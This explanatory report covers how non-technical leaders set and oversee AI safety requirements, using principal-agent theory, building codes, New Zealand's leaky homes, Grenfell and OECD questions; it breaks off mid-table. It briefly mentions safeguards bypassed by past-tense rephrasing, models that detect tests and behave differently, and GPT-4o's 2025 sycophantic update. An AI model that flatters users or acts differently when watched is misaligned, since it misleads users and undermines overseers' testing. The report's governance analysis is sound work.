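# How non-technical leaders set and oversee safety requirements for AI systems

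## What leaders decide and what engineers decide

Many of the people responsible for artificial intelligence (AI) systems could not build one. Chief executives approve the release of chatbots, hospital managers choose software for their wards, and ministers bring automated systems into public offices. Here, a leader is a person with authority over an AI system who does not build it. The organisation that builds the system is its developer, and the organisation that puts it to use is its deployer. Leaders control AI systems mainly through written rules about what a system must do and must never do, much as officials who are not builders control construction through building codes. Knowing how engineers make an AI system helps show which of those rules a leader can sensibly write.

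### How engineers make an AI system

Programmers write most software as instructions. If a bank wants its website to refuse transfers above a certain sum, a programmer writes a line of code to do that, and a colleague can confirm it is there by reading the code. General-purpose AI systems, which produce text, images or computer code on request, are built differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, which overlap in practice.

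Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they feed it to a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. Engineers call these strengths "weights", and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

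Post-training turns the raw model into something people can use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. Then they have it respond to prompts, score the responses against several "reward signals" (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it) and adjust the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Next, the developer connects the model to an interface, tools such as web search, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. After releasing the model, the developer monitors and updates it. Updates can be frequent. OpenAI made five major ones to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT.

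The system's behaviour comes from its weights rather than from instructions written line by line, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The training objective also captures only part of what the developer wants. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model optimised to predict the next word when the developer wants a product that gives accurate and helpful information. Safeguards added later have unintended gaps, and researchers have got past them by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. The developer therefore has to test the finished model to find out what it does.

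Testing an AI system gives imperfect answers. A few hundred clean test runs are weak evidence about a failure that happens once in many thousands of runs. Standard tests can also miss errors. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Some models also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Computer scientists cannot yet give the quantified guarantees against specific harmful behaviour that regulators often demand in mature safety-critical industries.

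### Three decisions

Nobody can promise that an AI system will never misbehave, so leaders have to decide how much misbehaviour is tolerable and who may suffer from it. Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to answer patients' messages overnight. The more cautious engineers make it, the more healthy people it will send to the emergency department, and the fewer people with heart attacks it will tell to wait until morning. Engineers can adjust this balance, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how many needless visits are acceptable to avoid missing one heart attack, or whether patients who write poor English may bear more of the errors than everyone else. The hospital's leaders have to decide both, because they answer to the patients.

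Engineers decide how to keep the system within the limit, because they know whether better data, a different reward signal, a stricter filter or a nurse reading every tenth reply will help most. Neither engineers nor leaders should judge whether the system has stayed within the limit. The engineers want their work to pass, and so does a leader who has promised a launch date. That judgment needs independent assurance, which means checking by people who do not answer to those whose work they check.

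*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) gives an economic justification for this sort of division. Fama and Jensen broke decisions into four steps: proposing, approving, carrying out and monitoring. They argued that when decision-makers do not bear the financial consequences, organisations survive partly because they assign proposing and carrying out to some people, and approving and monitoring to others. The reason is that detailed knowledge is hard to pass on, so it is more efficient to let the people who have it propose and act, and to have others approve and check.

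Fama and Jensen allow an exception for small firms in which one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge. It can be efficient for those people to do everything, so long as they also own the firm and bear the consequences of their own mistakes. A small AI company run by its engineers might claim this exception, but the claim looks weak because much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders, such as the victims of AI-generated intimate imagery, rather than on the company's owners. The 1983 scheme also does not go far enough for safety in one respect. It assigns approval and monitoring to the same people, but a leader who has approved a release has a reason to hope that the monitoring finds nothing.

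The harder objection is that the three decisions overlap in practice. When OpenAI's engineers choose how much weight to give users' approval, they also influence how far the chatbot will flatter people at the expense of the truth. The technical setting is therefore also a choice about acceptable harm. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through policies and practices, and found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. If the leader doesn't set a limit, the engineers have to, because the settings need some value.

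Some developers write the division down. A developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and responding to each level of danger are usually called a frontier safety framework. Under the chip maker NVIDIA's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarize it, engineering teams document the results for models in the lowest risk classes, a business-unit leader has to approve models in the fourth of five classes, and an independent committee has to approve models in the fifth.

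Company boards often have a committee that could decide how much harm from an AI system to accept. Ammanath's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* reports a Deloitte survey in which 72% of boards had at least one committee responsible for overseeing risk. That figure only counts committees, so it doesn't show how many of them have stated how much harm they would accept.

### Why the leader depends on the people being overseen

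Economists call the leader's difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent who has somewhat different goals and knows more about the work. *Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025) distinguishes hidden information, where the principal cannot tell before delegating whether the agent is suited to the job, from hidden action, where the principal cannot see after delegating how carefully the agent is working.

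Suppose that a week before a launch, a chief executive asks the head of engineering whether the company's new customer-service assistant is safe. "The model passed our safety tests," the head of engineering replies, and the meeting moves on. The reply may be true, but the chief executive still does not know which tests the team ran, what score counted as a pass, who chose that score, or what the team left untested. Further questions might reveal that the team tried 400 requests for dangerous information, all in English, and that refusing 95% of them counted as a pass. They might also reveal that the team picked 95% after seeing the previous model score 96%, and that nobody tested how the assistant responds to a customer who asks about mixing medicines.

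Something similar happened in April 2025 at OpenAI, which does far more testing than this company. An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well to it. The company began to withdraw the update within days and later said that launching it had been "the wrong call".

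By OpenAI's own account, which gives no sign that anyone concealed anything, the testers' doubts reached the people who decided, who gave more weight to results from tests that did not measure what the testers were worried about. The company has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is qualitative. Leaders elsewhere can learn from the case that the principal-agent problem can arise even when staff are candid and the decision is made in good faith.

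Tight deadlines are usually thought to encourage shortcuts. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor, and engineers feel that pressure. However, Zhang and Papagiannidis describe a 2001 analysis by Austin in which very tight deadlines reduce shortcuts in software projects. When everybody often misses deadlines, being late stops looking like incompetence, and developers have less reason to hide problems. Setting impossible deadlines for AI safety work on this basis would be rash, but the mechanism does suggest that a leader will hear about more problems if a delay to fix one does not count against the person who reports it.

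The standard remedies do not fit AI safety well. A principal can watch how the agent works, which according to Zhang and Papagiannidis suits cases where the work is easy to observe and its results are noisy or slow to appear. Or the principal can pay by results, which suits cases where results are easy to measure. A leader without technical training cannot judge much by watching engineers, and serious failures may be rare and late, so a first year without them proves little. The remaining option is to buy information through audits or verification by outsiders, which costs money and never closes the information gap completely. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) uses the term "agency costs" for what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains despite both.

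More access to documents would not remove the difficulty either. Sharma (1997), in *Professional as agent*, argued that hiring professionals for knowledge-intensive work is intrinsically different from the ordinary relation between an owner and a manager. A leader may have the complete test log and still be unable to tell whether the tests were good. The engineers have a similar problem with the AI system itself. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies principal-agent theory to AI systems that act on a user's behalf, and treats the question of what such a system "knows" as scientifically open. The leader therefore relies on a report from engineers, who rely on tests of a system they only partly understand.

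Directors are even further from the engineering work. Jørgensen (2026) explains in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that they meet periodically, serve part-time and rely heavily on what management shows them. She expects AI tools to narrow this gap by letting directors analyse more for themselves. The tools may well help with the papers management supplies, but if the team never ran a test, there is no result to analyse.

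### Six working terms

The overnight message assistant at the hospital can illustrate the terms that leaders and engineers need to share. The figures are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | A statement of what a system must do or must never do, written so that someone else can check it | The assistant must tell every adult who reports chest pain to call an ambulance. |
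| Threshold | A level of risk, error or capability that triggers a decision fixed beforehand | If the assistant misses two chest-pain messages in a month, the hospital switches it off. |
| Evaluation | A structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves | Nurses send the assistant 5,000 scripted messages and count the emergencies it misses. |
| Safety case | A written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The supplier argues from the nurses' results and the hospital's staffing plan that the assistant is safe enough for overnight messages from adults. |
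| Waiver | Written permission to proceed although a requirement is not met | The medical director signs a 30-day permission to run the assistant before it meets the chest-pain requirement in Polish, with a nurse answering all Polish messages. |
| Stop authority | The recognised power to halt training, release or use | The senior nurse on duty may switch the assistant off without asking anyone. |

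People outside engineering easily confuse an evaluation with a safety case. An evaluation produces a result, such as three missed emergencies in 5,000 messages. A safety case is the argument that this result is good enough for these patients at this hospital. A reader can accept the result and still disagree with the argument.

NASA's *NPR 8715.3E*, a safety directive of the US space agency, treats requests for relief from requirements as an expected part of setting them properly. NASA defines a waiver as a documented authorisation that intentionally releases a project from a requirement. The documentation shows who accepted the risk. Who signs it matters too. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the investigators of the Columbia space shuttle accident recommended an independent authority responsible for technical requirements and for all waivers to them. This report calls a requirement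 non-negotiable when the technical team may not relax it and only a named authority can do so, in writing.

American offshore oil and gas regulation offers a clear model for stop authority. The Code of Federal Regulations section *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* (SWA is stop work authority, and SEMS is the operator's safety and environmental management system) gives all personnel the responsibility and authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility determines that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

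### Leaders of developers and leaders of deployers

The organisation that builds an AI system is often not the one that uses it. Bengio and colleagues mention the common case of a company that designs a customer-service chatbot powered by another company's general-purpose model. Each company's leader must set a safety limit, and the two limits can differ. The developer's leader might accept a general chatbot that gets one in 200 questions about medicine doses wrong, if its answers carry a warning. A hospital manager who wants patients to use the same model could reasonably reject that error rate.

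The two leaders also control different things. The developer's leader can order more training, delay a release or cancel it. Those decisions have wide effects because a small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. The deployer's leader can decide what the system is for and which people it will deal with, enable staff to catch its mistakes, and stop using it. A public official may also lead a deployer, such as a benefits agency, or may instead write the rules that developers and deployers must follow.

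Deployers usually know less about an AI system than its developers, who tend to limit what they share about training data, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security or intellectual property. *Governing AI Agents* notes that organisations adopting an AI agent are likely to have limited information about its abilities beforehand, especially in a new setting. The deployer's leader therefore depends on the supplier's experts as well as the organisation's own, but has authority only over the organisation's own.

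The developer can also change the system after the deployer has approved it. OpenAI did not proactively announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. An organisation that had tried the model in the middle of that month and found it satisfactory had a noticeably different model by the 25th.

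## What building codes show about setting rules for work one cannot do

City councillors vote on building codes, although few of them could calculate how much weight a beam will bear. The codes bind builders because people who can do such calculations check the work at fixed points and can stop it. A leader who wants to set safety requirements for an AI system needs similar checks. American practice is a convenient example because most of the country works from the same model codes.

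### How a building code binds a builder

The International Code Council, a private association, publishes model codes and revises them every three years. Engineers, architects, fire officials and manufacturers argue over the details, such as how wide a staircase must be. A state legislature or city council then turns an edition into law, often with amendments. For example, the model code for houses has required sprinklers in new homes since 2009, but most states have removed that requirement, largely because of the cost. Legislators don't need to know how to design a sprinkler to weigh the price of a house against the lives that sprinklers would save.

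Suppose a developer wants to build a six-storey block of flats. An architect draws the plans, and an engineer signs the structural calculations. The city's plan reviewer then checks the drawings against the code. If the stairs are too narrow, the reviewer sends the plans back, and the architect can fix them cheaply because nothing has been built. Once the plans comply, the building department issues the permit that the developer legally needs to start work.

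Inspectors then check the steel in the foundations before the builder pours the concrete, and the frame, pipes and wiring before plasterboard covers them. The builder has to leave this work exposed until an inspector approves it, and an inspector who finds it already covered can have the plasterboard torn out. After a final inspection, the city's building official issues a certificate of occupancy, and nobody may lawfully move in without it. The official can order a halt to work at any time if it is dangerous or breaks the code.

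| Step | Who acts | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the model code | Engineers, architects, fire officials and manufacturers | How materials behave and why earlier buildings failed |
| Adopting the code as law | Legislators | What the public will pay and what risk it will accept |
| Plan review and permit | Plan reviewer | How to read drawings and calculations |
| Inspection in stages | Inspector | What sound work looks like on site |
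| Certificate of occupancy | Building official | Whether the building passed every inspection |
| Stop-work order | Building official | How to recognise dangerous or unlawful work |

Building codes give a modestly paid inspector power over a rich developer, because the building must stay empty and earn no rent until the developer shows that the work complies. A city would have much less power if it had to prove a danger in court before it could keep tenants out.

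Builders can also ask to use a different material or method from the one in the code. A qualified building official may approve it if the applicant shows that it is at least as safe. Architects can therefore try new things even under a detailed code.

### One fire rule written two ways

A prescriptive requirement specifies the method or material the builder must use. A performance-based requirement specifies the result and leaves the method to the builder. For the wall between a flat and the corridor that everyone on the floor uses to escape, a prescriptive rule might require wooden studs no more than 40 centimetres apart, with 16-millimetre fire-rated plasterboard on each side. A performance-based rule might require the wall to keep a fire in the flat out of the corridor until everyone on the floor has left.

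An inspector can check a rule about plasterboard thickness with a tape measure. Nobody can check a rule that neighbours must have time to escape a fire just by looking at the wall, because that time depends on how fast the fire would grow and how long the neighbours would take to wake up. But the escape rule allows a builder who invents a better wall to use it, even if the plasterboard rule would prohibit it unless an official approved an exception.

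Codes often compromise by setting a requirement such as that a wall must survive an hour in a test furnace. The builder may choose any material, and a laboratory can measure the result. But the test is only a proxy for what the public cares about, which is whether people get out. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, distinguishes performance-based rules partly by how specific the required outcome is and how close it is to the regulator's goal. The furnace rule is more specific than a rule that people must be able to escape, but further from the goal. Coglianese concludes that policymakers cannot assume all performance-based rules work equally well.

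Performance-based rules appeal to people who cannot do the work themselves, because someone can write the escape rule without knowing anything about plasterboard. According to May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, supporters also expect builders to reach the goal more reliably, have more reason to innovate and spend less on compliance. Montgomery and McLaughlin use the American railway and aviation regulators to show how an agency can move from design rules to performance rules. Performance rules should also last longer where methods change quickly, as they do in AI.

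However, somebody still needs the technical knowledge. May reports Gunningham and Johnstone's argument that performance-based rules may cost less to write, because the drafters need less technical understanding, but more to enforce, because the standards are vague and the enforcers lack expertise. Enforcing the escape rule takes a fire engineer with a computer model and someone else who can judge whether the model is sound. A leader who chooses a performance-based rule because it is easy to write has mostly shifted the difficulty to whoever checks compliance.

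Fire safety can be hard to check because fires start and spread in many ways that are difficult to model, and because deaths also depend on what people do in the smoke. May cites a survey in which only 20% of officials involved in writing codes felt comfortable naming a number for acceptable loss of life. If officials don't name one, fire engineers in practice set the standard using their own expertise. AI engineers do the same when their leaders set no limit on harm.

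May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, studied performance-based and related rules for buildings, food, fire and nuclear power, and called accountability for results the "Achilles' heel" of the approach. Results can be expensive or impossible to observe, and regulators then cannot hold anyone to them. May adds that weak accountability can open the way to subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

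*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes how firms exploit this weakness. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during the test. (AI models that detect tests pose a similar problem, though it can arise without any engineer intending it.) Other firms stay within the law but pass the test in the cheapest way they can, even if that does little to serve the test's purpose.

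A performance-based rule can also fail when everyone obeys it honestly. American regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults could not open them easily either, so some left the caps off, which put children at greater risk of poisoning. Regulators later required bottles that adults could open but children could not. Regulators also first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and later discovered that air bags that passed could endanger children and smaller adults. An AI developer that measures only how often its chatbot refuses dangerous requests could make the same mistake, because a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

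Prescriptive rules have their own weaknesses. May notes that they push inspectors towards what is easy to observe, which may not be what matters most. A builder can follow every instruction about materials and still put up a building that fails in a way the drafters did not foresee. Coglianese criticizes governments for adopting performance-based rules on the strength of theory and rarely studying how they work in practice, though he does not argue against using them.

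### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand is the best-known example of what can go wrong. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the government replaced prescriptive rules with a performance-based building code, in force from 1 January 1993, to encourage innovation and efficiency. Local councils enforced the code, but builders could instead hire private certifiers, whose certificates councils had to accept. As May points out, the law behind the code did not require inspections during construction.

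Builders began using new kinds of outer wall, including panels finished to look like solid plaster. Water got behind the panels, and the timber frames rotted. The first signs appeared in the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national scandal only in 2002, when the *New Zealand Herald* began a long series of articles. Reports then suggested that up to 18,000 homes leaked. The British trade magazine *Building* later put the number at 89,000 homes built between 1992 and 2002, a quarter of all new homes in those years.

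*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers that put the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives that as the lowest of several estimates, equal to 6% of the country's annual output. The highest, NZ$33 billion or 18% of annual output, assumes that 110,000 homes each cost NZ$300,000 to repair or replace.

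May summarises the two official investigations. The code gave too little detail about keeping out moisture, and officials had approved no method for showing that a wall would do so. Councils and certifiers could not judge the new walls, and many certifiers had little training. Developers could also build where the council was lenient or use a private certifier. When the lawsuits came, insurers stopped covering certifiers, and many had to close because the law required them to hold insurance.

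May blames the performance-based code for only part of this. Walls also leaked in parts of the United States and in Vancouver, where the authorities banned the type of cladding until they had updated the requirements. He thinks New Zealand would probably have had leaky walls under its old prescriptive rules too, but would have noticed them before they became a crisis. In his view, better checking was feasible, but the country was unwilling to pay for it.

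A writer in Building Today, a New Zealand trade magazine, defends the code more bluntly, saying that no leaky building complied with it. If that is right, the code was strict enough as written, and councils and certifiers approved tens of thousands of homes that broke it. That would answer the criticism that the code was too lax, but it would strengthen May's criticism of the checking.

The reformers also misjudged how much they did not know. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* distinguishes risk, which people can assess, from uncertainty about what the new rules would bring. It describes how insurance and lawsuits failed to identify and price the main causes of leaks, and how councils worked separately and had only weak ways to report back what they learned. In 2004 New Zealand replaced the system with one that, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*,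 was still performance-based but more conservative.

### Grenfell Tower

England had plan checks, site inspections and completion certificates, but they did not prevent a worse disaster. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of social housing in west London, spread to the outside of the building and reached the roof in less than half an hour. Seventy-two people died. During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the concrete tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

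The building regulations required the outer walls of a building to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given its height, use and position. The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire concluded in 2019 that the tower's walls had broken this rule. As in New Zealand, the written rule already prohibited what the builders did. But "adequately" gave an architect or inspector nothing to measure, so in practice they turned to the government's guidance, Approved Document B. It accepted outer surfaces with a rating called Class 0, which was based on tests of small samples and predicted poorly how a whole wall would burn.

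In its final report, published in September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry criticised the government for leaving the guidance in place. A large-scale test in 2001 had shown that panels with this kind of core burned violently, but officials neither published the result nor tightened the rules. The Inquiry also found that the makers of the panels and insulation had been systematically dishonest. Celotex, which supplied most of the insulation, had added fire-resistant boards to the wall it built for a fire test and left them out of its description. The architect and contractors each assumed that someone else was responsible for the safety of the materials. The council's building inspectors issued a completion certificate without properly examining the choice of materials.

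An official who had read only the regulations and the certificate would have thought the tower safe, because the regulations set the right goal and the certificate recorded that the inspectors had done their job. To discover the danger, the official would have had to ask which test the panels had passed and whether that test resembled a fire on a tall building. Asking these questions doesn't require an engineering degree, though judging the answers may well require one.

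The government's first big change to the rules was prescriptive. In December 2018 it banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats more than 18 metres high, with a few exemptions. An inspector can enforce the ban by looking up a material's fire classification, without deciding what "adequately" means.

Reform of the wider system has taken longer. Edwin Coe's *The Government’s Annual Report 2026* records that ministers accepted 49 of the final report's 58 recommendations in full and the other nine in principle. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) tracks 61 recommendations, including three left over from the Inquiry's earlier report. The government reported that it had completed 30 by 10 September 2026 and expected to finish the rest by the end of 2029. The Building Safety Regulator became a separate public body in January 2026, as a step towards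 a single regulator for construction. It is still reviewing Approved Document B.

The Inquiry had also asked for an independent panel to consider whether people with a commercial interest should carry out building control. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) came out alongside that panel's report. The question also matters for AI, because a developer may choose and pay its own external auditors.

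Correcting a building rule does not repair the buildings already standing. At the end of July 2026 the government was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres tall with unsafe cladding, and builders had finished repairs on 1,833 of them, or 39%. AI can be faster to fix, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user within days, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. But a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

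### How far AI resembles a building

The people who draft building codes know a great deal about building materials. Fire-rated plasterboard made this year will behave much like plasterboard made last year, and laboratories have run many fire tests on it. Codes also draw on a long record of disasters. May mentions the Iroquois Theater fire in Chicago in 1903, which killed 602 people, and the Cocoanut Grove nightclub fire in Boston in 1942, which killed 492. Each led to new fire-safety provisions.

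AI has no comparable record. Large numbers of people began using general-purpose chatbots only at the end of 2022, and developers have replaced their models many times since, so a model's good record is limited evidence about its successor. Waiting for a record to build up would also mean accepting accidents in order to learn from them, which is a poor plan if some of them could be very large.

The inside of an AI model is also harder to inspect than the inside of a wall. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) compare ordinary software to an engine, whose parts engineers can check separately before checking that they work together. They think most machine-learning systems are more like the human body, because engineers cannot check them part by part. An inspector who looked at a model's weights halfway through training would not find a defect as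 easy to recognize as a missing pipe. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems because engineers have difficulty verifying the AI's components in detail.

Pouget and Zuhdi contrast AI standards with the European specification for HIV tests, which sets out how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, and what score it must reach. The EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system and that its data have "appropriate statistical properties", terms as open to interpretation as "adequately" was in England.

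Standards bodies are supposed to fill in the detail, but Pouget and Zuhdi wrote in March 2024 that the European ones were reluctant to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, which those bodies regard as a matter for lawmakers. The two also reported that the European Commission's research centre had assessed eight promising AI standards and rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

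When regulators lack the science to set a limit, they often require a process instead. For example, after an *E. coli* outbreak killed four children in 1993, the American government made each meat plant identify where contamination could occur and monitor those points. May explains that inspectors could enforce a limit on *Salmonella*, because studies supported one, but had no such basis for *E. coli*. There they checked only that the plant was testing. Many inspectors did not know enough microbiology to judge the plants' plans. One plant had repeated problems for about 18 months before its owner, ConAgra, recalled 19 million pounds of beef.

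The AI Act's requirement that developers run a risk management system is the same type of rule. It is reasonable while the science is immature, and it at least makes developers write down their reasoning. But checking that a developer has a process reveals little about whether its model is safe, and few accredited inspectors exist for AI who could judge the process itself.

### Proposals for a building code for AI

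Some researchers think a code could still work despite these differences. In 2013 the computer scientist Carl Landwehr proposed one for ordinary software in a paper called *A building code for building code: putting what we know works to work*. The subtitle suggests an answer to the complaint that the field is too immature, which is to write rules only for the parts that engineers understand. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, has since published building codes for the security of software in medical devices and power systems. The medical-device code includes measures such as using programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

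*Building Code*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, applies the idea to AI by describing minimum standards that developers would have to meet to get approval or liability insurance. The standards would give developers concrete guidance and reduce risk to the public. CSIRO also acknowledges two drawbacks. Developers could not start building a system, or could not sell it, until an authority had approved it, and governments might take a long time to enact a code.

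CSIRO's examples of codes already in use are the IEEE codes for medical devices, power systems and internet-connected devices. These show that engineers can agree on rules for conventional software, but they are weak evidence that anyone could write such rules for a model's behaviour. They are more relevant to the ordinary software around the model. An inspector can confirm that a system keeps a log, that a filter is switched on, that an off switch works, and that the system cannot send a payment without a person's approval. A code limited to such checks would not stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice, but it could prevent some accidents, and a government could adopt it without waiting for a science of model behaviour.

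CSIRO's suggestion about insurance needs more caution. New Zealand's certifiers had insurance, and it didn't stop the leaks. Insurers can only charge a sensible price when they can estimate the odds of a loss, and for a new AI system with no record of losses, the insurer may know no more about those odds than the leader does.

Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, expects standards to vary between industries and says each should state the required performance, what developers must disclose about their data, how to validate the system and protect it against attack, and what level of risk is acceptable. He would compare that risk with the risk of not using the AI system, rather than with zero. This partly makes up for the short record of AI systems. A hospital may have no history of losses for an AI assistant that answers messages overnight, but it can count how many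 emergencies it misses now, when nobody reads the messages until morning. The comparison helps less when the system does something that no person did before.

Standards would also make clear which company in the supply chain is responsible for what. Without them, the confusion over responsibility seen at Grenfell could also happen with AI. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to a hospital, and all three could assume that somebody else has tested it on medical questions.

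Yoo also describes governments becoming less concerned with harm and more with productivity. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, advised ministers to regulate outcomes where possible, because rules about particular technologies quickly become outdated. The government has since shelved its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. The Commission is probably right that detailed rules about AI methods would soon be out of date. But New Zealand's government had similar hopes for its building industry in 1991, and its experience suggests that a country should pay for people who can measure outcomes before it chooses to regulate them.

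### What a leader can borrow

The division of labour between leaders, engineers and independent checkers applies to AI with little change. Leaders can also withhold permission to release a system until someone has shown that it complies, and they can give a named person the power to stop the work.

The practice of inspecting buildings in stages partly applies to AI. Nobody can inspect a half-trained model the way they can inspect a half-built wall, but some evidence is easiest to collect early. A developer can record where its training data came from while collecting it, and may struggle to reconstruct that record a year later. The pass mark for a safety test is also more credible if someone writes it down before the engineers see the score.

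The certificate of occupancy does not transfer well to AI. It can remain valid for decades because a building mostly stays the same after inspection, and an owner who wants to alter the structure needs a new permit. AI models change much more often, so an approval should apply to a particular version and use, and lapse when either changes.

No method reliably makes a model's behaviour safe, so leaders cannot prescribe one the way a building code prescribes plasterboard. They have to set performance-based requirements for the model's behaviour, but they can set prescriptive ones for much of what surrounds it. A hospital manager might require an off switch for an AI assistant at the night nurse's desk, and anyone can check that by pressing it. If the manager also requires the assistant to recognise patients who are having a heart attack, the hospital will need a test, a pass mark and a competent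 person, independent of the supplier, to run the test.

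## How much technical knowledge a leader needs

A hospital manager can order a test of an AI assistant without knowing how to design the test, but has to understand the result well enough to act on it. Many leaders would struggle with that. WilmerHale's *AI In the Public Interest* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 66% of boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI, and a third said AI was not on their agenda.

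For each important system, these directors should be able to explain ten things without notes or an engineer in the room, including what the system is for, how it could do the most harm and what nobody has tested. They don't need to learn how to train a model. The list below borrows from the chemical industry, where executives have long been responsible for plants they could not design.

### The OECD's questions for chemical executives

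In 2001 an explosion at a fertiliser factory on the edge of Toulouse killed 31 people and seriously damaged about 10,000 homes. The OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012) is guidance on preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, for chief executives and directors whose companies could cause them. It attributes past accidents partly to leaders who lacked the information to make good decisions, did not recognise that things were getting out of control, or did not understand the consequences of a change.

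The guidance lists eight questions for leaders to ask themselves. Do they know their organisation's major accident risks? Do they know its main vulnerabilities? What are they doing about them? How concerned are they about the level of risk? How confident are they that every safety system works? Do they look for bad news as well as good? Who do they blame after an incident? Are they doing all they can to prevent a major accident? The OECD repeats all eight in the third edition of its guiding principles on chemical accidents.

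A longer self-assessment has 39 questions under five headings: leadership and culture, risk awareness, information, competence, and action. Leaders score 1 if the answer is yes and they could easily demonstrate it, 2 if they are unsure or the work is under way, and 3 if they think there is a gap. The OECD tells them to answer by themselves before discussing the gaps with their staff, and not to hand the questions to the safety manager. An executive who has to ask the safety manager whether she understands the plant's risks does not understand them well enough.

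Many of the 39 questions apply to AI with hardly a word changed:

- Do leaders remove barriers that stop bad news from reaching them?
- Do bonuses encourage production at the expense of safety? (For an AI developer, this would mean bonuses for meeting launch dates.)
- Does the company check how each change to equipment or staffing affects safety? (For AI, the obvious change is a model update.)
- Do audits check that a procedure controls the risk, or only that people followed it?
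- When the company contracts work out, does it keep enough knowledge to be an "intelligent customer"?
- Have leaders learned from incidents at other companies?

Other OECD questions need adapting to AI. The OECD asks whether leaders visit their plants. The manager of a hospital that uses an AI assistant could instead spend an hour each month reading real conversations, with patients' names removed, and another hour trying to make the assistant fail. The OECD also asks whether a company applies the same safety standards everywhere in the world. An AI developer could ask whether its model is as safe in Polish or Swahili as in English.

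A few of the OECD's questions apply poorly to AI. The OECD expects leaders to understand how their company prevents and controls major hazards. A chemical engineer can explain to them why a relief valve opens at a certain pressure, but nobody can yet explain as fully why a model refuses a dangerous request, so an honest AI executive would often have to give a score of 2 or 3. The OECD also expects leaders to track indicators that could warn of a major accident. Small leaks can be such an indicator in a chemical plant, but it is much less clear which small failures of an AI system come before large ones.

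The 39 questions also leave out two matters that are important for AI. They don't cover how a test differs from real use, presumably because a steel tank behaves the same during an inspection as at any other time. They also don't cover whether some groups of people suffer more of the errors than others.

The guidance is based on the experience of an expert group from chemical and oil companies, regulators and trade associations. It includes no data on whether leaders who score well have fewer accidents. Its questions are still a sensible starting point because they cover knowledge a leader would need to make any decision about safety.

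### Ten things a leader should be able to explain

The table returns to the hospital's overnight message assistant. The facts in the good answers are invented.

| What the leader must explain | Question for the team | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system is for | Who may use it, and for what? | "Adults, for questions about symptoms. It sends anything about children or prescriptions to a nurse." | "It can help patients with almost anything." |
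| The worst credible failure | What is the worst thing it could plausibly do, and to whom? | "It could tell someone having a heart attack to wait until morning, and that person could die." | "Every new technology carries some risk." |
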